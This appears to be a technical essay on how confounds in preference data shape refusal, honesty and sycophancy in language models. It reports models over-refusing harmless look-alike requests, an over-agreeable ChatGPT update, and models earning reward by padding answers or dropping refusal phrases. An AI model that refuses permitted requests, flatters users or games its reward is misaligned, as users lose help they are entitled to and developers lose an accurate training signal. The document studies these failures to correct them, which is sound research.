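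Feedback from users about their own conversations may be riskier than annotators' labels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly preferred an AI that validated them unconditionally. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said a new reward based on user feedback had contributed to the problem. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users who tried it responded well.

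### When length and detail are part of quality

A fair objection is that longer, more detailed answers are often better, so a scorer that prefers them is working correctly. The objection is quite strong for honesty, because admitting that a file was missing makes a message longer, and explaining the reasons for a doubt takes more words than hiding it. A developer who penalised length could end up penalising disclosure.

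A counterfactual pair, in which two responses give the same information but one is padded, can partly test a scorer for length bias. If the padded response scores higher, the scorer is at fault, even if length is useful elsewhere. A model trained with that scorer can earn reward by padding, which is easier than finding more facts.

But a rewriter that lengthens an answer often adds something useful too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a needlessly long answer, the rewrite adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, both of which a reader could reasonably want to know. The human votes help here because they show whether people who read the same two answers thought the extra detail was worth having. Exaggerated pairs also reveal little about how people judge ordinary amounts of a feature, since people who dislike an answer stuffed with jargon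 may still appreciate one precise technical term.

Vagueness presents the reverse difficulty, because making an answer vaguer always removes information. If the specific answer to a scientific question is true, a scorer that prefers the vague one therefore misjudges quality. If the scorer can't check whether the specific answer is true, it may be reasonable to prefer a few safe generalities to a precise claim that could be false.

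Developers have to decide what the training is for, because counterfactual pairs can't settle that. People chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so a developer who wants helpful answers might count lists as part of quality, but for a developer who wants to teach honesty, lists are a confound. To test whether a scorer rewards disclosure itself, that developer could write two accounts of the same failed task in the same length and format, one that mentions the missing file and one that instead describes steps that worked.

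## Appropriate refusal, trigger words and stock phrases

The confounds for calibration and honesty were features of the response, but refusal also has one in the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary safety data, then asked it how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon. The model refused both requests, beginning each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information on how to", and advised caution when handling balloons.

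One confound is the wording that the balloon question shares with harmful requests, and the other is the stock apology. Kim and Kim took their refusals from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset, where 1,922 of the 2,163 responses open with a standard refusal phrase and then give a reason.

Anything that depends on the request alone cancels out of the margin, so a trigger word can affect the comparison only by changing how much a refusal adds to the score. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if a response refuses, $H(x)$ be 1 if the request is harmful and $T(x)$ be 1 if it contains a trigger word, with each equal to 0 otherwise. A simple model of the margin is

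$$m = \big[a + b\,H(x) + c\,T(x)\big]\,\big[R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big].$$

Developers want a large $b$, a negative $a$ (so that the model answers harmless requests) and a $c$ of zero. Suppose every request in the data is harmful and contains a trigger word, and the refusal is always preferred. Any large value of $a + b + c$ then fits the labels, including a large $a$ alone, which describes a model that refuses everything. Adding ordinary harmless requests, with the answer preferred, rules out that model but doesn't show whether harm or the trigger word is the reason to refuse. To separate the two, the data need harmless requests with trigger words or harmful requests without them.

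### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless requests that look harmful and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated requests of the first kind, including a subset of especially hard ones, and some toxic requests to catch models that answer everything.

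A single word can have a large effect on these tests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated word, such as a slur or a term for a violent crime, to the end of harmless prompts that a small Qwen model refused less than 1% of the time. The refusal rate rose 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. But the model almost always treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have interpreted the prompt as a different request.

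Their other experiment avoids this problem by keeping the meaning the same. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most two points, so the drop didn't come just from rewriting and retesting prompts that the model had happened to refuse.

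They conclude that a benchmark's refusal rate depends partly on its vocabulary. Models also differ in which words they are sensitive to. When the researchers ranked words by their effect on each model, the other models' rankings correlated with the small Qwen model's at 0.36 to 0.76. A model that does well on one set of look-alike prompts could therefore do badly on another.

### The harmless parts of a harmful request

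Harmless wording can also become a refusal trigger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request for help making a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse this request may come to associate refusal with making a video and with the phrase "Can you help me", though both are harmless.

To test this, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents from it "legally and securely". They gave each rewritten request back to GPT-4o, kept it if GPT-4o answered, and otherwise repeated the extraction. They also produced three sets of looser versions, one by paraphrasing the remainder, one by allowing one element to be dropped, and one by allowing any number to be dropped.

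They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. The table shows how often it refused these harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training on harmful requests alone | With general harmless data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a training request | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrase of the remainder | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
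| Any number may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After training on harmful requests alone, the model refused almost every request in the table, which is what a large $a$ would produce. The last column is more informative. General harmless data reduced the refusals, but the model still refused most requests worded like the training data, and refused fewer as the wording became less similar.

Llama 2, trained with a variant of the method, showed a similar decline: it refused 67% of the remainders and 32% of the loosest versions. Part of that gap existed before training, when it refused 22% of the remainders and 3% of the loosest versions.

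These requests come from the training set, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem. Xue and colleagues therefore also looked at Koala, a set of general questions to chatbots. The Koala questions that the trained Llama 2 refused were closer to the remainders in the model's internal representations than the questions it answered were.

### A small set of matched examples

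If the model lacks examples that pair trigger wording with a helpful answer, developers can supply them. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus either about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, or 248 harmless examples made from the remainders.

| Requests | Refused before training | Refused after training with 22,000 general examples | Refused after training with 248 matched examples |
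|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |

The matched examples worked much better than the general examples, though the model still refused most of the hard look-alikes. A Qwen model gave similar results. So did reinforcement learning in place of fine-tuning, except that neither set of examples then caused many refusals of maths problems or database queries. However, models trained with matched examples complied with harmful requests more often than those trained with general examples, though still far less often than before safety training.

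The two harmless sets differ in size and origin as well as wording, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of matching. Training on the looser versions is a better test. With one element allowed to be missing, the model refused 55% of the Koala questions, almost as many as with the general data. With any number missing, it refused 60%. The benefit therefore seems to require harmless examples very close to the harmful ones. The looser versions also lowered compliance with harmful requests a little, so some of the extra safety came from the model refusing more of everything.

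The fine-tuning used single responses. In preference data, the equivalent of a matched example would be a pair whose request has the trigger wording, with a chosen response that answers it and a rejected response that refuses.

### Giving the reason without the apology

Kim and Kim kept the requests the same and changed the refusals. They had a language model split the refusals to 256 harmful requests into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. They then fine-tuned four base models on different combinations of these parts, always with the same 1,024 general examples. In one version, the reason named the requested activity, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

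The table shows how often each model complied with the harmless look-alikes in XSTest.

| Model | Stock statement and reason | Stock statement only | Reason only | Reason that names the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Removing the stock statement had only a small effect on compliance with harmful requests. On one test, the Llama model complied with 2% of them with or without the statement. On another, its compliance rose from 2% to 6% without it. When the reason named the request, the rates were 4% and 5%. Across all four models and both tests, naming the request caused a small but consistent increase in harmful compliance, of one to eight percentage points over the full refusal. On four further sets that included jailbreak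 attempts, the reason-only Llama model complied 20% of the time, compared with 21% for the one trained on full refusals.

The gain doesn't come from the reasons being longer. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, making it about as long as a stock statement, models trained on the shortened reasons still complied with far more of the look-alikes than models trained on stock statements did.

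Much of the damage comes from repetition; the words of refusal don't fully explain it either. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason reduced the Llama model's compliance with the look-alikes from 0.71 to 0.44, although the phrase is friendly and contains no refusal. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one gave 0.55. If all the responses to harmful requests open with the same words, a model can learn to produce that opening whenever a request looks risky, before identifying what the user wants. It has to identify the request before it can write "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Consistent with this, moving the stock statement from the beginning of the refusal to the end raised the Llama model's compliance from 0.39 to 0.60.

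In a further experiment, Kim and Kim trained the Llama model on reasons alone, adding the stock statement only when the request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 0.88 to 0.72, while compliance with requests containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. About 51 training examples were enough to produce this effect.

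The result for "money" is less clear. Compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the stock statement accompanied that word, but it also fell to 0.42 when the statement accompanied any of the other four. With only 50 test requests per word, the six-point difference is three requests.

All of these models learned from single responses. There is less evidence about DPO, which trains on preference pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen refusals, in pairs where the model wrote the rejected response. Training on human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other skills. Neither problem occurred when the model wrote the refusals itself, under instructions to refuse. The cause may again be that the author's style predicts the label, in this case whether a response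 is chosen or rejected.

The same shortcut would explain why the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when Wang and colleagues trained on the GPT-4o pairs that had left their models easy to attack.

### Counting refusals by keyword

The simplest way to measure refusal is to search responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This works well if models refuse with stock phrases, as many have. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

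Keyword counts are less reliable for such models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that keywords agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of responses to XSTest, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a keyword search on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the search flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the model had declined indirectly.

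These errors are a serious problem when training changes the stock phrase. The reason-only models rarely apologise, so a keyword count would miss many of their refusals, exaggerating their improvement on harmless requests and making them look dangerous on harmful ones. It would also count an apology followed by useful help as a refusal. Kim and Kim instead used a judge model with strict criteria. By that measure, the reason-only Llama model complied with 71% of the XSTest look-alikes, close to the 74% that human annotators found. With a more lenient judge the figure was 81%, because that judge accepted vague advice that withheld what the user had asked for.

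*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using keywords to measure over-refusal, partly because a classifier built to detect harmful content usually undercounted refusals. This is a good reason not to use a harm classifier, but keywords are still unreliable for comparing models that refuse in different words. The paper notes that they depend on consistent phrasing, which base models don't reliably produce.

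Xue and colleagues used keywords to detect refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, and list this among their limitations. The bias probably matters less in their comparison, because both models had learned from the same refusals. But the matched examples might have changed how the model declines as well as how often.

The same confound can enter the training reward. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge whose instructions define refusal as declining directly with phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". A model trained against this judge could earn reward by dropping the phrase while still withholding the answer. The method averages the judge's score with that of a general reward model, which should reduce the reward for empty answers.

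### Which refusal pairs would a large-margin filter keep?

Some developers already filter safety pairs by margin. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, give each response a risk score and keep a pair only if the two scores differ by more than a set amount. They also require the chosen response to be acceptably safe in absolute terms. They do this to remove noisy pairs.

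A pair that teaches a model to answer the balloon question would probably fail this filter, because neither the answer nor the refusal is risky. The pairs most likely to pass have one response that refuses a plainly harmful request and another that complies in full. This is an inference from how the filter works, not an experimental result.

The scorer may also favour the apology itself. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the beginning of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 judge models which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4o chose the apologetic version more often than the original, by 83 percentage points. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology by at least 39 points, one was almost neutral and one preferred the original. These are older judges, and the effect was much smaller when they compared responses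 from different models, with apologies shifting win rates by at most 15 points.

Suppose a scorer gives 4 points for avoiding harm and 1 for apologising. The margins would be:

| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Apologises and refuses | Complies | 5 |
| Harmful | Refuses with a reason only | Complies | 4 |
| Harmless look-alike | Answers | Apologises and refuses | −1 |

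A filter that requires a margin of at least 3 removes the look-alike, and one that requires 4.5 also removes the refusal without an apology. The remaining pairs would then all fit the rule "apologise whenever the request looks like this", and could not be used to separate $b$ from $c$ in the earlier equation.

However, the outcome depends on the scorer. A reward model that rewards helpfulness could score the balloon answer much higher than the refusal, and the filter would then keep the pair the developer needs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that the usual safety pairs reinforce narrow refusals, and scores responses for both helpfulness and harm when building its own pairs.

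Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *DOG-DPO*. They selected 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs in several ways, trained models on each selection with DPO and measured over-refusal on XSTest. One method favoured pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed most in a model's internal representations. This difference is related to a margin but isn't one, because it doesn't indicate which response is better.

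| Pairs used for training | Over-refusal, Gemma-3-1B | Over-refusal, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| All 259,000 | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| Random selection | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| Largest differences | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Difficult pairs removed (SDPO) | 26.9% | 15.4% |

Selecting the largest differences didn't increase over-refusal. With 250 test requests, most of the gaps between methods are small enough to be due to chance. The pool also came from five safety datasets of mainly risky requests, so it probably contained few harmless requests that resemble risky ones for a selection method to discard.

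SDPO is closer to a filter on implicit margins. It trains a model with DPO once and then drops the pairs that the model found difficult. If difficult means high loss, these are the pairs with small or negative implicit margins. For a model that already over-refuses, these pairs would include many harmless requests that it should answer. SDPO made little difference on the two small models, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its selection refused 39% of the harmless requests in another test, WildJailbreak. The selection methods that needed no trial run showed no such failure. This is consistent with the inference about filtering, though SDPO's selection may have differed in other ways.

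Selecting large differences did make the model less safe. When *DOG-DPO* ranked pairs only by the size of the difference, without also requiring variety, the success rate of attacks on one test rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. The paper suggests that this ranking picked pairs that were too easy and too alike. In its printed examples of pairs with large differences, the chosen response to a harmful request nearly always refuses outright and the rejected one usually complies. Some of those refusals begin with an apology, but several go straight to the reason.

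## What selecting large margins does to the data

The scorer in the refusal example gave fixed points for avoiding harm and for apologising. Real contributions vary from pair to pair, so write the margin as

$$M = V + C,$$

where $V$ is the part that comes from the intended property, such as honesty, and $C$ is the part that comes from the confound, such as a confident tone. Suppose that, with the two responses in random order, $V$ and $C$ are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The confound is then dominant. These numbers are an illustration and don't describe any particular dataset.

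For normal variables, the best estimate of $V$ is proportional to the margin:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{Cov}(V, M)}{\text{Var}(M)}\,m = \frac{1}{1 + 9}\,m = 0.1\,m.$$

On average, a margin of 5 contains 0.5 from honesty and 4.5 from tone. Honesty's share is 10% rather than 25% because the shares are proportional to variance, and tone's variance is nine times as large as honesty's.

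*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same formula for a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise. It calls the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies this noise model to the difference between two scores, which doubles both variances, so the share doesn't change. A confound such as a confident tone can do more harm than noise, because a model can easily learn it from the selected pairs, while noise has no pattern to learn.

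### Four cases

A filter's effect depends on where the labels come from and what the scorer measures. In the table, $V$ and $C$ are differences between the chosen response and the rejected one. The first three filters keep the 10% of pairs with the largest margins, and the last drops only the pairs with negative margins.

| Case | Mean of V, before and after | Mean of C, before and after | Confound favours the chosen response, before and after |
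|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct labels, confounded scorer | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0 → 5.1 | 50% → nearly 100% |
| 2. The confounded scorer also assigns the labels | 0.25 → 0.65 | 2.3 → 5.9 | 90% → nearly 100% |
| 3. Correct labels, scorer measures V alone | 0.8 → 2.1 | 0 → 0 | 50% → 50% |
| 4. Correct labels that favour hedged answers | 0.8 → 0.9 | −2 → +1.1 | 25% → 73% |

In the first case, the chosen response is always the more honest one, so $V$ is always positive and averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. Tone is unrelated to the labels, so the tone difference averages zero. The filter keeps only pairs with margins above 4.7, and few pairs reach that through honesty alone. As a result, the average $V$ rises only slightly, while the average tone difference rises to 5.1. Here the filter amplifies the confound by creating a mean bias that the data didn't have, which *Selective Tie Learning* also names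 as a cause of DPO's reliance on confounds.

This happens even when the confound isn't dominant. If its standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 3, the same filter raises the mean of $V$ to 1.8, so it mostly selects for $V$. But it also raises the mean of $C$ to about 0.5, and the confound favours the chosen response in 84% of pairs. Filtering on a confounded margin always introduces some bias, which grows with the confound's variance.

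In the second case, the scorer also chooses the winners. The label then agrees with honesty in

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 60\%$$

of pairs, and keeping the top tenth raises this to 75%. So the usual argument for filtering is correct here, since large margins do have more accurate labels. However, the label's agreement with tone rises from 90% to nearly 100%. The average contribution of tone more than doubles, but so does that of honesty, and the ratio between them stays at 9 to 1. In the linear model of DPO, the filter doesn't change the relative weights of $V$ and $C$ either, because the model learns the scorer's own mixture with or without it.

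In this case, the filter removes the 10% of pairs whose label goes against the confound, in all of which honesty outweighed tone. A neural network that tends to learn easily extracted features would then have almost no examples left in which the label goes against tone.

A developer could easily make a dataset of this kind by accident. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judge models compare two summaries, name the better one and rate their preference as slight, clear or decisive. A developer who turned these verdicts into preference pairs and kept only the decisive ones would be using the same judge to pick the winner and to measure the margin. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, well below the 90% in the illustration, and some of the longer summaries were probably better.

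Advocates of filtering have the third case in mind, in which the scorer measures only honesty. The filter then more than doubles the average honesty difference and leaves tone as uninformative as before. Such a scorer could even repair labels that a confounded scorer had assigned. Starting from the labels in the second case, keeping the tenth of pairs with the largest $V$ would leave only correct labels, reduce the mean of $C$ from 2.3 to 1.3, and raise the share of counterexample pairs from 10% to 32%. But a scorer given only the text can't measure honesty this cleanly.

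### Correct labels that the scorer dislikes

In the fourth case, the questions are often too hard for the model, so the correct choice is usually a hedged answer. The scorer scores confident-sounding responses higher, so $C$ averages −2. Dropping the pairs with negative margins removes 65% of the data, although every label was correct. The chosen response sounds more confident in 25% of the original pairs and 73% of the remaining ones.

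Filtering reverses the average bias and shrinks it from 2 to 1.1, so "amplify" isn't quite the right word. A model trained on all the pairs might learn to hedge too often, while the filtered pairs favour sounding sure.

Developers use filters of this type. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked several public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that in the remaining pairs, the labels may be arbitrary or the two responses may be almost identical. For their own mixture, UltraMix, they kept only pairs in which the chosen response scored higher.

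When a reward model and a label disagree, either could be wrong. The agreement rate is far above the 35% in the illustration, so these datasets as a whole don't resemble the fourth case, though their hedged answers might. Djuhera and colleagues also report that models trained on UltraMix did better on most benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, so the filter caused no obvious harm there. But they also selected pairs by prompt quality and task, so the effect of this one rule is hard to isolate.

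*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a more cautious version. A pair's label had to match the ranking from a "gold" reward model, trained on labels that people had verified, and also the ranking from either a set of judge models or the best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed. Requiring two scorers to match removes errors that only one of them makes, but does little about a bias toward confident answers if both share it.

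Some developers correct suspicious labels instead of dropping them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the fifth of the data with the lowest preference strength made its reward model worse, and that reversing those labels made it better. If the labels are wrong, reversing them recovers useful data. In the fourth case, reversing them would make a fifth of the labels wrong, and nearly every reversed label would favor the more confident answer.

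### When the parts are correlated, or the confound is rare

The four cases assume that honesty and tone are independent. They may not be, since an honest answer to a hard question usually sounds less sure than an invented one. If their correlation is $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{1 + 3\rho}{10 + 6\rho}\,m.$$

Honesty's share of the margin rises to 19% with a correlation of +0.5 and is −7% with a correlation of −0.5, where larger margins go with less honest choices. If the scorer also assigns the labels in the negative case, the more honest response is labeled as preferred in 44% of pairs before filtering, but in only 35% of the tenth with the largest margins. The noise argument then fails, because the pairs with the largest margins have the least accurate labels.

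The sign changes when $\rho$ falls below −1/3. If $V$ had a larger variance than $C$, it would not change at any correlation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves more generally, for normal variables, that optimising a measure also improves the true goal if the goal varies more than the error in the measure, even when the goal and the error are correlated. A dominant confound violates that condition. Under this model, a filter can reduce the intended property only if the confound is dominant, although it can introduce a bias even if the confound isn't.

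The effect of selection also depends on the shape of the distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers the expected true utility of cases whose utility plus error exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, expected utility keeps rising if the error has light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. If the error's tails are heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the utility's, expected utility falls back to its average before selection.

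A rare stock phrase can have a similar effect. Suppose it contributes nothing to the margin in 90% of pairs, +9.5 in 5% and −9.5 in the remaining 5%, which gives the same standard deviation of 3 as before. If the labels are correct, a filter for the top 5% of margins selects exactly the pairs in which the chosen response benefits from the phrase. Their average honesty difference is 0.8, the same as in the unfiltered data. With a normally distributed confound, the average would be 1.1.

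Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors also have light tails, but a large bonus for one rare phrase could easily go unnoticed in scores over all responses. Their result for light tails also requires error and utility to be independent, which they warn is probably not the case in practice.

### The counterexample pairs that disappear

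Averages don't show that the filter also removes most of the counterexamples. These make up half of the original pairs in the first case, and tone lowers their margins. A counterexample can have a margin above 4.7 only if honesty alone contributes more than 4.7, which happens about twice in a million pairs. Even dropping only the negative margins, which keeps 60% of the data, cuts the share of counterexamples from 50% to 17%. The counterexamples that remain are those in which honesty differs more than tone does, so the filter removes the cases in which a small difference in honesty should override a large difference in tone.

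Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured this loss in classification, where researchers often train on a selected part of a dataset to save computation. One common score for selecting examples is EL2N, the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. It is small when the model is confident and right, so keeping the examples with the lowest scores resembles keeping those with the largest margins.

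They balanced the classes in a set of car photographs in which nearby objects predict the class of car, then selected a tenth of the photographs. Because the classes were balanced, their measure of bias can be converted directly into how reliably an object indicates a class. The object most strongly tied to one class appeared with that class 96% of the time in a random tenth, 77% in the tenth with the highest EL2N scores, and 100% in the tenth with the lowest, so the easy examples contained essentially no photographs of that object with the other class.

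Scores based on an image's position in a pretrained network's representation left the bias almost unchanged on this dataset, whether the researchers kept the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring images. The danger therefore comes from what the score measures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) also reports that the scoring functions commonly used for data selection depend largely on spurious features.

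The loss affected the trained classifiers. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on 40% of each of ten datasets and measured accuracy on the group where each classifier did worst, which usually consisted of examples that contradict the shortcut. The table shows the results for four of these datasets.

| Dataset | Random 40% | Easiest 40% by EL2N | Hardest 40% by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% |
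| MetaShift (photographs with varied backgrounds) | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% |

Keeping the easiest examples lowered worst-group accuracy on all of the ten datasets except CelebA. Keeping the hardest examples isn't a dependable remedy, because it beat random selection on six datasets but did worse on three, including both text datasets. The hardest examples can include mislabelled and very unusual ones, and Dharmasiri and colleagues found that selecting the hardest examples worked particularly badly when they kept only a small part of the data.

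### Keeping only confident predictions

A related problem appears in classifiers that answer only when they are confident. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested such classifiers on five datasets with known shortcuts and divided each dataset into groups by true label and shortcut feature. As the classifiers abstained more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group usually gained less than the others.

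On CelebA, where gender predicts hair colour, abstaining lowered accuracy for the worst group, which tends to be blond men. On MultiNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, abstaining on half of the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets. In one of these, which contains chest X-rays, a model can learn to recognise the tube used to drain fluid instead of the fluid itself. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

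Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that made the same number of correct and incorrect predictions but ignored groups when deciding where to abstain. The classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group, so making fewer predictions doesn't fully explain the larger gaps.

Their explanation uses the distribution of margins within each group. They define the margin of a prediction as the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence of $\tau$ removes every margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which leaves an accuracy of

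$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(m \ge \tau)}{\Pr(m \ge \tau) + \Pr(m \le -\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in a majority group are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on 84% of this group. When $\tau$ is 1, it is right on 96% of the cases it still answers. In a minority group with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because the model's confident predictions there are mostly wrong. If the minority makes up a tenth of the data, average accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, which hides the drop in the minority group.

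Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal, abstaining more often raises accuracy within a group if the model starts at 50% or above on that group, and lowers it otherwise. A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind the others. If its margins have the same bell-shaped distribution as everyone else's but shifted downwards, it never does better than it would under the group-blind reference.

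The second case in the earlier table works the same way, because the scorer in effect predicts which response is better and the filter keeps its most confident predictions. In half of the pairs, tone favours the more honest response, and the scorer is always right. In the other half, tone favours the less honest response, and the scorer is right only 20% of the time. Filtering raises overall accuracy from 60% to 75%, but accuracy on the pairs where tone favours the less honest response falls to almost zero.

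The argument applies less directly to the first and fourth cases, where the labels don't come from the scorer. In those cases, a filter on signed margins drops the scorer's confident mistakes. The remaining counterexamples have correct labels, so the harm comes from how few there are. Jones and colleagues also filtered the predictions of finished models and didn't train a model on the result, so their experiments don't measure how much a language model would learn from a filtered dataset.

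Before letting the model abstain, they trained it with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This made accuracy much more similar across groups, and abstaining then consistently improved accuracy on the worst group too. The equivalent for preference data would be to train the scorer until it judges pairs about equally well whichever response the confound favours, and only then filter by its margins. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, so a developer would have to identify the confound first.

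*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends auditing scoring functions for spurious correlations and reporting results separately for each group. A developer who filters preference pairs can do much the same by counting, before and after filtering, the pairs in which the confound favours the rejected response.

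## Experiments on filtering preference data by margin

Researchers who train models on filtered preference data disagree about which pairs to keep. Some keep "easy" pairs, in which a scorer rates the chosen response far above the rejected one. Others keep "hard" pairs, in which this margin is small or negative. Both groups report that training on a tenth or a fifth of a dataset can work about as well as training on all of it. Most of their experiments measure the general quality of the trained model's answers, which is a poor indicator of whether the filter amplified a confound.

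### Keeping the largest margins

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most pairs get only one label. Suppose the better response would win a share $p$ of many votes, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores. The loss averaged over all the votes would be

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

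whereas a single vote for the better response gives $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The two differ by $(1-p)\Delta$. Lin and colleagues conclude that this error is smallest for pairs with large margins, where $p$ is close to 1.

Their formula, however, multiplies an average over $p$ by an average over $\Delta^2$, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. If the scorer is accurate, $p$ equals $\sigma(\Delta)$, and the error is 0.09 at a margin of 0.2, 0.28 at 1.3 and 0.14 at 3. The error is largest at medium margins, so it gives little reason to drop the smallest ones.

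Their data support the simpler argument from noise. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each of 512 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time on more than half, and it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest differences, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40%. Large differences seem to go with clearer preferences, unless GPT-4 and the reward model share a bias.

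Lin and colleagues rank pairs by the absolute difference, so they also keep pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response much higher. In the earlier example with correct labels and a confounded scorer, keeping the tenth of pairs with the largest signed margins removed almost every counterexample to the confound, whereas ranking by absolute margin would leave counterexamples at about 25% of the data.

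Deng and colleagues use signed margins. In their theory, a label depends on the true difference in reward plus a random error. The errors flip some labels, so a model trained on those labels learns weights that are too small. Selecting large margins offsets this because the labels are more often right, and because the errors in the selected pairs tend to favour the chosen response, which pushes the weights back up. This helps when the errors are random, but not when they come from a confound such as a confident tone.

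Their method combines two scorers. A Skywork reward model supplies external margins, and a small Llama model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset, supplies implicit ones. They convert each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, with any margin of −2 or below counting as zero, and combine the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ as

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

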